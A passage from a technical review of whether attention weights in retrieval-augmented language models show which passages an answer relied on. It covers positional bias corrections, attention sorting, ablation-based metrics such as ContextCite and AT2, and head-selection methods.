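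These scores also formed a U, with passages at the beginning and end receiving more attention than those in the middle. The pattern remained after Hsieh and colleagues shuffled the passages, so the content of the first and last passages couldn't explain it. Attention sinks show that single tokens can attract weight whatever their content, and here whole passages did too. But the tenth passage received noticeably more attention when it was the relevant one, so content also had an effect.

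They therefore modelled the attention to passage x at position k as a sum:

Attn(x, k) = rel(x) + bias(k) + noise

If this model is right, a position that attracts more attention to one passage should also attract more to another, which was true for 83% of the pairs checked. A passage that receives more attention than another at one position should also receive more at a different position, which was true for 72%. Random numbers would give about 50% in both cases, so the model is a useful approximation with many exceptions.

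To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy passage at each position and measured its attention. Because the dummy's relevance is constant, any variation must come from its position. Subtracting its score from the real passage's score at the same position removes the bias:

corrected score = Attn(x, k) − Attn(dummy, k)

For example, suppose an irrelevant passage comes first and a relevant one stands in the middle.

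| Passage | Attention score | Dummy's score at the same position | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, irrelevant | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Middle, relevant | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The irrelevant passage has the higher raw score, but nearly all the attention it received was due to its position. After the scores are corrected for position, the relevant passage scores four times as high as the irrelevant one.

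Dividing by the dummy's score would also favour the relevant passage, at 2.2 to 1.1, but the two methods can rank passages differently. If the raw scores were 0.35 for the first passage and 0.16 for the middle one, subtraction would put the first ahead, at 0.08 to 0.06, while division would put the middle one ahead, at 1.6 to 1.3. Hsieh and colleagues tested both versions of the model and found that they fitted the data about equally well. The choice between them is therefore somewhat arbitrary, even though it can change which passage ranks first.

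The correction made attention much better at finding relevant passages. When the relevant passage was in the middle of 20, raw attention ranked it among the top three only 20.5% of the time, compared with 15% for picking three passages at random. At least for this model, a raw heatmap was almost useless for finding a passage in that position. Corrected attention ranked it among the top three 68.3% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a method that scores a passage by how likely the model is to write the question after reading it.

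### Changing the weights to remove the bias

Hsieh and colleagues then rescaled the model's attention weights on each passage in the last 16 of its 32 layers. Passages with higher corrected scores received more attention, while the total attention to all passages stayed the same. Changing earlier layers could make the output unstable.

They tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2, using the datasets Natural Questions and SynthWiki. SynthWiki asks about fictional people so that a model can't answer from prior knowledge. With the relevant passage in the middle, accuracy rose by between 5 and 15 points. The largest gain was from 60.3% to 75.2%, for Tulu-2 with 20 SynthWiki passages.

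Accuracy improved in 22 of the 24 combinations of model, dataset, number of passages and position. In the two exceptions, Vicuna-7B answered Natural Questions with the relevant passage placed first. In one of these, with 20 passages, its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 66.4%, presumably because the bias had been helping.

Redistributing attention among the passages changed the answers, so positional bias in attention must account for at least some of the positional bias in accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation between two U-shaped curves, but it doesn't show that a passage's attention score measures how much the answer relied on it. Hsieh and colleagues measured use by TF-IDF similarity, which counts the words that an answer shares with a passage and gives more importance to rare words. They did not test use by removing individual passages. In 74% of 712 wrong answers, the passage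 most similar to the answer was among the ten with the most attention. But an answer can share words with a passage that did not cause it, especially when a search system has chosen all the passages for their similarity to the question.

Hsieh and colleagues list several limits of their method. Positional bias may be more complicated than a fixed amount for each position, and its root cause is unclear. Removing the bias could also do harm in tasks where the beginning and end are the most important parts. The method needs extra runs of the model in proportion to the number of passages, because it has to place the dummy in every position.

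### Sorting passages by attention

An earlier method leaves the bias in place and moves the passages to suit it. *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) introduced SynthWiki and tested inputs of up to 30,000 tokens, or about 180 passages. In three open models based on Llama 2, passages near the end of a long input received far more attention than earlier ones. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect that models learn this bias in training, because the most recent words in ordinary text are usually the best guide to the next one.

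They also compared relevant and irrelevant passages at the same position. The relevant ones received much more attention on average, even when the model failed to use them in its answer. This matters for attribution because attention can pick out the right passage when the answer didn't come from it.

Attention sorting works as follows.

1. Run the model until it produces the first token of an answer.
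2. Calculate the attention that each passage receives at that step.
3. Reorder the passages by attention, with the highest last.
4. Repeat if necessary, then let the model answer from the reordered passages.

A relevant passage near the start may need more than one round of sorting to reach the end. Suppose the positional part of the score rises steadily from 0.01 at the start to 0.06 at the end, and relevance adds 0.03. A relevant passage in first place scores 0.04, which is higher than most distractors but lower than those near the end. Sorting moves it to a position where the positional part is about 0.04, so in the next round it scores 0.07 and moves to the end. One of the models improved little after two rounds, while the others were still improving after five. With contexts of 30,000 tokens, sorting more than doubled the accuracy of the weaker models.

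Hsieh and colleagues compared sorting with their own correction. Sorting had the higher average accuracy in five of the eight combinations of model, dataset and number of passages, although it uses the raw, biased weights. It can do well because the relevant passage doesn't have to receive the most attention in the first round.

If positional bias were the only reason for repeating the sort, correcting the bias first should make one round enough. Tang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (June 2026). They set aside the passages with the most attention, treated the rest as irrelevant, and used those, rather than a dummy, to estimate how attention varied with position. They then corrected each passage's score by subtraction or division and sorted once. The table gives accuracy on 600 SynthWiki examples of about 28,000 tokens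 each.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One round, raw attention | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One round, corrected attention | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five rounds, raw attention | 95.5% | 70.7% |

With the first model, one ordinary round already moved the relevant passage almost to the end, which left little to correct. With the second, which has a strong bias towards the end of its input, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one round and five.

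Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting has benefits beyond correcting bias. Alternatively, their estimate of the bias may have been too crude. A passage far from the end that receives almost no attention may provide too little signal for any correction to recover, whereas sorting moves the passage closer to the end and measures it again. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper, which human authors reviewed. The system also chose the correction's settings using the same examples it used for the final results. This should have made the correction look better than it is, which makes its shortfall more convincing, at least for this model and dataset.

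### Telling the model which documents to use

Zhang and colleagues used words in the prompt to shift the model's attention. They tested questions that require facts from two documents and gave the model 18 documents, divided into beginning, middle and end blocks of six. On MuSiQue, a dataset based on Wikipedia, Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of the questions correctly when both relevant documents were in the first block and 18.7% when both were in the middle block. When each block had one, accuracy was 21.5%, closer to the lower figure. They call this the "Weakest Link Effect", because an answer that needs two facts fails if the model overlooks either one.

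Zhang and colleagues then told the model which two documents contained the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 7.3 points when the documents were in the first block, 12.1 points in the middle and 11.0 points at the end. The two documents also received a larger share of the model's attention to all documents, mainly in the deeper layers. They conclude that models often fail because they overlook a document, not because they can't combine the facts.

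The attention maps are weaker support for this than they appear. They cover one model and a selection of examples that favours the instruction. They also show only cases where the relevant documents came first and second, which is where the instruction helped least on MuSiQue. They therefore don't show whether attention shifted in the same way when a document was lost in the middle.

As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the instruction also reduces the number of documents the model has to consider from 18 to two, which could make the question easier in ways other than redirecting attention. The instruction may therefore have caused both the shift in attention and the gain in accuracy, without the shift causing the gain. Hsieh and colleagues' experiment is more informative on this point because they changed the attention weights directly and left the text unchanged.

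### Whether attention tracks use across positions

When passages are in different positions, their attention scores are only loosely related to how much the model uses them. Attention tends to be high in the positions where older and smaller models use passages best, and Hsieh and colleagues were able to change accuracy by redistributing it. But raw scores from different positions aren't comparable. In the worked example, the irrelevant first passage scored 0.30 because of its position, and removing it might not change the answer. Comparing passages at the same position is more reliable, although a relevant passage can still receive high attention without determining the answer.

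High attention to the first passage can also mean that the model uses that passage more because of its position. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the relevant passage came first and 53.8% when it came tenth. The passage's text was the same, so only the model's ability to use it had changed. A heatmap can't distinguish this effect from high attention that doesn't reflect use.

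The dummy correction can't measure reliance either, because it subtracts everything that depends on position, and reliance does vary with position. It aims to give a passage the same score wherever it appears, even if the model relies on it heavily in one place and hardly at all in another. This makes the corrected score suitable for finding relevant passages.

To settle how closely attention and reliance are correlated, an experiment would have to measure accuracy, the attention each passage receives and the effect of removing it, using the same passages throughout. None of the main experiments measured all three.

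| Study | Accuracy by position | Attention to passages | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | All passages, or all distractors |
| Peysakhovich and Lerer | Yes | Yes | No single passage |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No single passage |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Only with the relevant documents first | All documents, or all distractors |
| Behera and colleagues | Yes | Only to the first tokens of the input | The relevant passage |

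There may be no published study that measures a passage's position, the attention it receives and the answer's use of it together. Behera and colleagues came closest. In their comparison of transformers of different sizes, models that concentrated more attention on the first tokens also tended to have a larger advantage at the start of the context. But the models also differed in size and general ability, and attention to the first few tokens is not a passage attention score.

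With 20 passages, the missing experiment would take only 21 runs per question, one with the relevant passage in each position and one without it. The same runs would provide the attention weights. To test whether the attention to an irrelevant first passage is purely positional, the researcher should block attention to that passage or replace it with filler, since deleting it would move all the others.

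## Averaged attention compared with ablation and with marked evidence

Even a biased attention score is useful if it is usually highest for the right passage, but researchers test this in different ways. Some remove the highest-scoring passages and measure how much the answer's probability falls. Others check whether people marked the same passages as evidence, or whether using the scores improves a system's answers. Averaged attention does well on some of these tests and badly on others.

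### The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

In the ContextCite paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues define two measures for any method that scores sources, which can be passages, sentences or words. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the log-probability of the original answer R when the k highest-scoring sources are all missing:

drop_k = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the k highest-scoring sources)

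With k = 1, this is the leave-one-out effect of the method's first choice, so no method can beat leave-one-out itself on that test.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all of a method's scores, not just the highest. Park and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for methods that trace predictions to training data. To calculate it, a researcher picks several random subsets of the sources and measures the answer's probability with each. The predicted value for a subset is the sum of the method's scores for the sources in it. The LDS is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted values and the measured probabilities, and is 1 if both rank the subsets in the same order.

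The bridge example has only eight possible selections. The table adds invented probabilities for the four selections that were not measured earlier and gives the predictions from three sets of scores.

| Passages kept | Probability of "1932" | Summed attention | Mean attention | Leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.0025 | 2.78 |
| A and B | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.0019 | 2.80 |
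| B and C | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.0021 | 2.75 |
| A and C | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.0010 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.0015 | 2.77 |
| A | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.0004 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | −0.02 |
| None | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summed attention ranks passage A first, and removing A gives a top-1 drop of only 0.03. Mean attention ranks B first, and removing B gives a drop of 2.77. With k = 2, summed attention has the larger drop, 3.28 from removing A and B, compared with 2.44 for mean attention from removing B and C. A method that ranks the main source second can still score well with a larger k, so the top-1 drop is the better test of whether a heatmap's brightest passage mattered.

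The LDS is 0.50 for summed attention, 0.62 for mean attention and 0.95 for the leave-one-out effects. Mean attention gives all four selections that include B higher predictions than the four that don't, which is the only distinction that matters here. It scores only 0.62 because it orders the selections wrongly within each group, where the probabilities barely differ. Kendall's τ had the same weakness in Jain and Wallace's experiments. A mediocre LDS therefore doesn't prove that a method missed the important passage.

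### ContextCite's benchmark

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used both measures to compare ContextCite, which fits a surrogate model to the results of randomly removing sources, with simpler methods. They took up to 1,000 random examples from each of TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, a collection of news articles for the model to summarise. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini generated the responses. Each source was a sentence, and each sentence of a response got its own set of scores. The attention method simply averaged the weights over all heads and layers and summed them over the tokens of each source.

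Averaged attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini, although the recipe and the datasets were the same. A developer therefore can't assume that a heatmap recipe that works on one model will work on another. The paper shows these results in charts without printed values, so the size of the gap is hard to state precisely.

Further tests added Mistral-7B and MS MARCO, a dataset of Bing queries and web passages. ContextCite, using only 32 runs per response, again did better than the alternatives. One alternative, attention rollout, traces attention back through the layers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it less effective than plain averaging. Rollout did better in Abnar and Zuidema's tests, but they compared it with attention from single layers, in a model that did not generate text.

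The benchmark favours ContextCite in one respect. ContextCite learns from random removals and the LDS tests it on more of them, whereas averaged attention isn't fitted to the effects of removing text. This is fair if the question is what removal would do. But it means a poor result for the average doesn't show that the weights contain little information about reliance. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later got reliable scores from AT2, which learns how much to count each head, even where the plain average was quite inaccurate.

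Few studies have repeated these tests on newer models. AT2's tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, the direct successors of the two original models. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026) used the same three datasets with Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models, but none of the four methods it compared was based on attention.

### Marked evidence and removal in one study

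In *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested an attention method at passage level against human labels and passage removal. The method matches a span of the answer, such as a date, to the passage it came from. For each token in the span, it averages the attention over the heads of one middle layer and keeps only the two document tokens with the highest weights. It then discards tokens that stand alone, since these are often attention sinks, and chooses the passage with the highest total weight.

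Ding and colleagues noticed that this basic version has trouble with sentences like "The company earned one million dollars and two million dollars in 2012 and 2013, respectively". When the model is about to write "one", it hasn't yet written "2012", so its attention at that point may not distinguish the passage about 2012 from the one about 2013. Their full method uses a grammatical parser to find the other words that belong to the same fact and adds the attention from those words.

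Ding and colleagues compared both versions against a method based on gradients and one that looks for similar internal vectors in the answer and the documents. They used two datasets, QuoteSum and VERI-GRAN, in which human annotators had marked the evidence for each span. The table shows how often each method chose the marked evidence, and how much the span's log-probability fell when they removed the method's choice. The weights, gradients and vectors came from Qwen2-7B, which also wrote the answers for the removal test.

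| Method | Marked evidence, QuoteSum | Marked evidence, VERI-GRAN | Drop, QuoteSum | Drop, VERI-GRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | | | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Gradients | 71.3% | 64.5% | 5.70 | 3.47 |
| Similar vectors | 80.4% | 67.1% | 5.85 | 3.47 |
| Attention | 79.4% | 70.9% | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Attention with parsing | 93.3% | 84.6% | 6.17 | 3.48 |
| Largest possible drop | | | 6.41 | 4.03 |

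On VERI-GRAN, basic attention agreed with the annotators more often than either older method, but removing the passages it chose had much less effect. With parsing, attention beat the vector method by 17.5 points on marked evidence and by only 0.01 on removal.

The change of target may not explain all of this difference. For the human labels, Ding and colleagues used the answers supplied with the datasets, but for removal they used answers the models wrote. The spans also came from different selection procedures. If the spans in the removal test were shorter, the basic method would have had fewer attention weights to work with, which would help explain why parsing made such a difference there.

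More surprisingly, another model's attention worked just as well. When Ding and colleagues used Llama 2's attention weights to attribute Qwen2's answers on QuoteSum, the drop was 4.60 for the basic method, compared with 4.08 for Qwen2's own weights. With parsing, the drops were 6.18 and 6.17. They present this as an advantage because the method can then explain answers from closed models. But since Llama 2's weights can't reflect what happened inside Qwen2, the method probably works by finding the passage whose content matches the answer, which in these datasets is usually the passage the model relied on. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are mostly verbatim quotations from the documents. For the removal test, they also selected spans that a separate program had identified as sensitive to the context, which would tend to exclude anything the model could have written from memory.

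They also used attention to replace the citations that models had written themselves. Success meant that the cited passages supported the sentence, so this tested corroborative attribution rather than reliance. For Qwen2's answers on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, recall rose from 57.4 to 65.7 and precision fell from 53.3 to 49.0. The combined score improved slightly, from 55.3 to 56.1.

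The basic method is also fast, taking about 23 milliseconds per span on QuoteSum, compared with 2.9 seconds for gradients. For an interface that shows readers where to check a quotation, speed and agreement with human judgement may matter most.

### Ranking, placing and filtering documents

Much of the work that finds attention useful aims to improve RAG systems rather than explain their answers. In *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) studied how attention weights vary with a document's quality and position, the type of token and the way of combining the weights. They then used the weights to rank documents, decide where to place them and filter out irrelevant ones. They report that this beat the baselines and improved the system's use of its documents without any training. They judged success by the whole system's performance, which an attention score can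 improve without predicting the effect of removing any particular document.

Re-rankers are judged by whether they place documents that people rated relevant near the top. Chen and colleagues measured how much each part of their method contributed on four datasets. Using the attention from all the question's tokens, instead of only the last one, improved the results by an average of 13.7 points on questions that need one document and 17.1 points on questions that need several. Subtracting the scores for an "N/A" question added 9.3 and 6.1 points, respectively.

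The change that produced the larger gain also makes the score less suitable for explaining an answer, because only the last token's attention contributes directly to the prediction of the answer's first token.

Attention can also indicate whether the search step found anything relevant. *AttnComp* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions from two datasets with either retrieved documents of different ranks or 20 random Wikipedia documents, and measured attention in 16 heads of one layer. Attention to the first input token rose as the documents became less relevant, as one would expect of an attention sink that absorbs unneeded weight. But it was fairly stable across the sets of retrieved documents, so it may be better for detecting a complete failure of retrieval than for telling good results from mediocre ones. The experiment did not examine the model's answers.

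*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) makes the stronger claim that attention can serve as a proxy for whether a model has effectively incorporated retrieved evidence. It reports that a simple classifier trained on attention distributions could identify contextually relevant tokens with over 97% accuracy. This result supports a narrower conclusion, that attention contains information about which tokens are relevant. Even that conclusion requires comparing the accuracy with a baseline, because if only 3% of the tokens were relevant, a classifier that labeled every token irrelevant would also be 97% accurate.

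### Relevant passages and used passages

Part of the disagreement about attention is therefore about what it should identify. Ding and colleagues' annotators marked evidence for an answer, re-ranking benchmarks mark documents relevant to a question, and the ablation measures test what a particular model relied on. These are often the same passages, but when they differ, a method can find one kind and miss another.

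Suppose the model in the bridge example answers "1941" with a probability of 0.70. Removing passage C lowers that probability to 0.10, while removing B raises it to 0.85. A ranking that puts B first is correct about relevance, because B contains the opening date. But it is a poor explanation of why the model answered "1941", with a top-1 drop of −0.19 compared with 1.95 for a ranking that puts C first.

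*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) measures the distinction between a document's relevance and its use. It scores each document once for relevance, according to the retriever, and once for influence on the generated text. A document counts as influential if its share of the total positive influence is more than 1.5 times an equal share, which with three passages means more than half. The paper then compares the average retriever scores of the influential documents with those of the rest.

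A passage can be enough to answer the question without the answer depending on it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* measures sufficiency and dependence separately, using the share of correct answers instead of the probability of one response. It first calculates how much the full context improves accuracy, then how much of that gain the top-ranked segments recover on their own and how much disappears when they are removed. With Llama-3-8B, the top segment chosen by the TokenShapley method recovered 46% of the gain, but removing it eliminated only 6%, presumably because the rest of the context could supply the same information. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the other three methods' scores for this model are all multiples of one eighth after rounding, which suggests that they depend on a few questions or on heavily rounded accuracies.

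Finding the passages that would improve an answer is a different goal from finding the ones it relied on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions, used ContextCite to find the sentences each answer relied on, and had the model answer again from those sentences alone. The new answers were better on average on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They suggest that the model sometimes identifies the right sentences but misinterprets them because of irrelevant text, so removing that text helps. They add that this pruning can't fix an answer that relied on the wrong source. If passage C led the model to answer "1941", pruning by reliance would keep C and might discard B. Pruning by relevance would keep B, so attention could be more useful for improving the answer even when it explains the original one less well.

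A developer can test a heatmap for a particular answer with one extra run, by removing the brightest passage and measuring the top-1 drop. A large drop shows that the answer relied on that passage, although another passage may have mattered more. For a long context, Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking ContextCite's surrogate model by calculating the LDS on a few removals that were not used to fit it. The same check works for attention scores, and it would show whether a model's averaged attention predicts the effect of removal poorly, as Phi-3-mini's does.

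## Selecting and weighting individual attention heads

Averaged attention can predict the effect of removing a passage badly even if some individual heads predict it well. Suppose the model in the bridge example had only two heads. When it is about to write "1932", one head attends mainly to dates and the other to the beginning of the input.

| | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
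| Head 1 (dates) | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 (beginning of the input) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.31 | 0.275 | 0.075 |

A has the highest average weight, although head 1 clearly gives the most weight to B. The average doesn't show this, because two identical heads with weights of 0.31, 0.275 and 0.075 would produce the same numbers. Researchers have therefore tried to find the informative heads, or to learn how much each head should count. They disagree about what makes a head informative, and what their scores can show depends on the definition they use.

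### Heads that copy from the context

In 2024, Wu and colleagues described "retrieval heads" in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short, unrelated sentence in a long text and asks the model to repeat it. According to *Reading Citations from Attention* (2026), an anonymous conference submission that builds on this work, a head scored well if its largest weight fell on the token the model was copying at that moment. In the bridge example, a head would get credit if its largest weight was on "1932" in passage B as the model wrote "1932".

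Only a small set of heads behaves this way, and disabling them substantially reduces a model's ability to recall facts from a long text. This is causal evidence that the model needs these heads to copy, but it doesn't show that the passage they attend to most determined a particular answer.

Retrieval heads also seem to persist through further training. Wu and colleagues found that the heads' scores in a base model and its chat version had a correlation above 0.8. Between different model families, the correlation was below 0.1, so a list of retrieval heads for Llama can't be reused for Qwen.

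The copying test can miss heads that retrieve information, because answers often paraphrase a passage or combine several. Li and colleagues and *Reading Citations from Attention* both make this criticism. Later work, such as *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, has looked for heads that retrieve information without copying it.

### One head as a source of citations

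*Reading Citations from Attention* uses a single head to decide which sentences to cite. To choose the head, the method has the model answer questions about 200 long documents, half in English and half in Chinese. A separate sentence encoder turns each clause of the answer and each source sentence into a vector, then matches each clause with the most similar sentence. A clause counts as supported if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7 and as unsupported if it is 0.65 or less.

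A head gains points when its largest weight falls inside the matching sentence while the model writes a supported clause. It loses points when its largest weights stay within any one sentence during an unsupported clause. For example, if its largest weight falls in the matching sentence for four of the five tokens in a supported clause (0.8), and in a single sentence for two of the five tokens in an unsupported clause (0.4), its score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The method keeps the head with the highest average score, which for Llama-3.1-8B was head 18 in layer 13.

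To cite sources for a new answer, the method averages this head's weights over the tokens of each clause in the answer, then adds up the averages within each source sentence. It cites the sentences with the highest totals if the attention is concentrated enough, and otherwise cites nothing.

GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the answers on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long documents. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of statements with adequate support and the share of citations that are relevant.

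| Model | Citations from matching similar text | Citations written by the model | Citations from one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | 23.3 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.5 | 56.9 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.0 | 19.7 | 83.5 |
| LongCite-8B (trained to cite) | not tested | 72.0 | 86.4 |

The head did much better than matching sentences with the encoder that helped select it, so its attention must contain information that the encoder lacks. Adding more heads made the results worse. With Qwen2.5-7B, F1 fell steadily from 82.7 to 81.2 as the method averaged the top three, five and ten heads. Taking the mean of the weights in each sentence instead of the sum lowered F1 to 77.4.

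These results concern corroborative attribution. The submission claims that the head reveals which evidence the model used, but the reported tests measure whether cited sentences support the answer and never remove one to see whether the answer changes. In one of the submission's examples, the question was when an arena was completed. LongCite-8B wrote that a hockey all-star game took place at the Office Depot Center in Florida, "which was completed in 1998". The model cited a sentence about the arena's location, while the head pointed to a sentence about the game. The submission presents this as a success for the head, but neither sentence gives the year. The model may have taken 1998 from another sentence or from prior knowledge, and only removing text could settle that.

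The submission also states no limits of its method. Its limitations section is about an unrelated topic, the merging of fine-tuned models.

### A classifier trained on answer tokens

*Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* used a logistic regression to identify relevant tokens with over 97% accuracy. For each token in the context, the inputs were the fractions of each head's attention to the context that went to that token. The regression multiplied each fraction by a learned coefficient and converted the total into a probability that the token was relevant.

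For training, the researchers chose questions that a model answered wrongly without the context and correctly with it. They labelled context tokens "utilized" if they belonged to the correct answer and "non-utilized" if they did not. They sampled 2,000 tokens of each kind and used half of the data for testing. Accuracy was 97.4% to 98.0% across six Llama 2 and Mistral models, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

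This accuracy would be less useful in practice, where most tokens are irrelevant. The three passages in the bridge example have 460 tokens, and only "1932" in passage B is part of the correct answer. If the classifier mislabels about 2% of relevant tokens and about 2% of irrelevant ones, it will flag about nine irrelevant tokens along with "1932".

The labels are a bigger problem. The model needed the context to answer correctly, so the context as a whole mattered. But the researchers labelled individual tokens by comparing them with the correct answer, not by removing them. If two passages contained the date, the labels couldn't show which one the model had relied on. Someone explaining a finished answer could find the same tokens by searching the passages for the answer's words. The classifier is more useful while the model is still writing, when the answer isn't known. The researchers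 used it then to raise the probabilities of the context tokens it flagged.

In their classifier, about 5% of the heads had large coefficients, and ten heads were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The weaker heads were also useful, since a classifier that used only the 500 worst still reached about 90% accuracy. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that a single head makes better citations than ten, because that comparison used a plain average of the heads, while the classifier learned a coefficient for each. Weak heads may add noise to an average but still help a method that can weight them.

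### Heads that change when a sentence disappears

Li and colleagues used ARC-JSD, their leave-one-out method, to find the sentence with the largest effect on an answer. They then ran the model with and without that sentence and recorded every attention head's output. Using a technique called the logit lens, they converted each output into next-token probabilities as if it were the vector at the end of the model. They considered the heads whose probabilities changed most to be relevant to context attribution.

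Most of these heads were in the higher layers, on most datasets and in models from the Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. The feed-forward stages that changed most were in the middle and higher layers. Li and colleagues think this partly agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that retrieval heads were in the middle and higher layers.

However, the method may favour late layers. Removing a sentence changes the vectors in every later layer, so a late head's output can change even if the head never attended to that sentence. The logit lens also suits late layers better, because their vectors are closer to the form the model turns into words.

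Causal tests of these heads gave mixed results. When Li and colleagues disabled the ten highest-ranked heads, the total Jensen-Shannon divergence over the model's answer was 2.23 on average. Disabling ten random heads gave 1.53, but with a spread of 0.76, so some random sets probably had about as much effect as the selected ones. In a more detailed test with Qwen2-1.5B, they disabled one head or feed-forward stage at a time and found that disabling those with higher scores tended to reduce the accuracy of context attribution more.

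They also tried to improve answers by weakening the five highest-ranked heads and feed-forward stages whenever these seemed to push the model away from its answer. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that contradicted the evidence fell from 13.4% to 8.2%, compared with 12.7% when they weakened random parts of the model. But because they weakened heads and feed-forward stages together, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the heads.

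This work identifies attention heads that respond when an important sentence is removed. It doesn't test whether those heads' attention weights would have identified the sentence before its removal.

### How AT2 learns a coefficient for each head

AT2, short for "Attribution with Attention", does address that question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it to predict from attention weights what would happen if parts of the context were missing. Its score for a passage P is

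score(P) = Σ_l Σ_h θ_lh · a_lh(P)

where a_lh(P) is the total weight that head h in layer l puts on the tokens of P, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_lh is the learned coefficient for that head. The model in the bridge example has 1,024 heads and would need 1,024 coefficients, which stay the same for every question.

In the two-head model, suppose the coefficients are 1 for head 1 and 0.05 for head 2. Passage A then scores 0.02 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.05, B scores about 0.50 and C about 0.10. B now ranks first, whereas A ranked first when the same attention weights were averaged.

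The coefficients come from the following training procedure.

1. Let the model answer 2,000 prompts that include a context, and record its attention weights.
2. For each answer, mask a random half of the context's tokens and measure the probability of one sentence of the original answer. Do this 32 times with different random selections.
3. For each selection, add up the AT2 scores of the tokens that remained. This sum is AT2's prediction.
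4. Adjust the coefficients to make the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured probabilities, after converting these to the logit scale.

All the coefficients start equal, which is the same as averaging, so any improvement over the average comes from what AT2 learns from the ablations. The masking in step 2 is attention knockout in every layer and head. Unlike ContextCite, AT2 doesn't have to fit new coefficients for each answer.

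Step 4 uses correlation, which stays the same if all the predictions are doubled. AT2 is therefore trained to predict the relative sizes of effects within one answer, not their absolute sizes. A score of 0.50 doesn't correspond to any particular fall in probability, and a passage that scores 0.50 for one answer didn't necessarily matter more than a passage that scores 0.30 for another.

Training AT2 takes 2,000 × 32 = 64,000 forward passes, each of which is one run of the model over a text. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, and about an eighth of the time of the backward pass that a gradient method needs. ContextCite uses at least 32 forward passes per answer, so AT2 starts to save computation after about 2,000 answers, if the texts are of similar length. With only three passages, measuring every leave-one-passage-out effect takes four forward passes,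 so AT2 would start to save computation only after about 16,000 answers.

### AT2 against averaging, gradients and repeated ablation

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets: CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They compared it with averaged attention, the size of the gradient at each token, and ContextCite's method using 32 to 256 ablations per answer. They scored each method by the linear datamodeling score and the top-5 log-probability drop, using either sentences or single tokens as sources.

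AT2 did better than averaged attention and the gradient method throughout. It performed about as well as ContextCite's method with a substantial number of ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. The paper shows the margins only in charts. The gradient method was also a simple one that summed the absolute values of the gradient without multiplying them by the token vectors.

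AT2 can compete with ContextCite, which performs new ablations for every answer, because it estimates a fixed number of coefficients from all 64,000 ablations at once. With 32 ablations, ContextCite has to estimate a coefficient for every source in a text that may contain thousands of tokens.

The coefficients also worked on data that AT2 hadn't been trained on. A version trained on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, performed similarly to one trained on the dataset used for testing. The Dolly version used only instructions that came with a context. AT2 also did well with sentences as sources, although it was trained only on single tokens.

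The large learned coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread fairly evenly in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer therefore can't replace the training with a rule of thumb such as "use the middle layers".

Only one experiment tested whole passages, the units a RAG heatmap shows. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the passages in 4,000 HotpotQA examples, kept the highest-scoring ones and asked the models to answer again. The answers improved more with AT2 than with averaged attention or with 32 ablations per answer. This test measures the quality of the new answer, not which passages the original answer relied on, so the only evidence that AT2 predicts reliance comes from removing sentences and tokens.

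AT2 again did better than averaging and gradients on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In this test, the sources being scored were parts of that reasoning. In RAG, if such a model copies the date from passage B into its reasoning and then answers from the reasoning, the final answer may depend little on B as long as the reasoning stays in the input. A developer would have to trace the answer to the reasoning and then the reasoning to the passage.

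### Ablation as the source of the evidence

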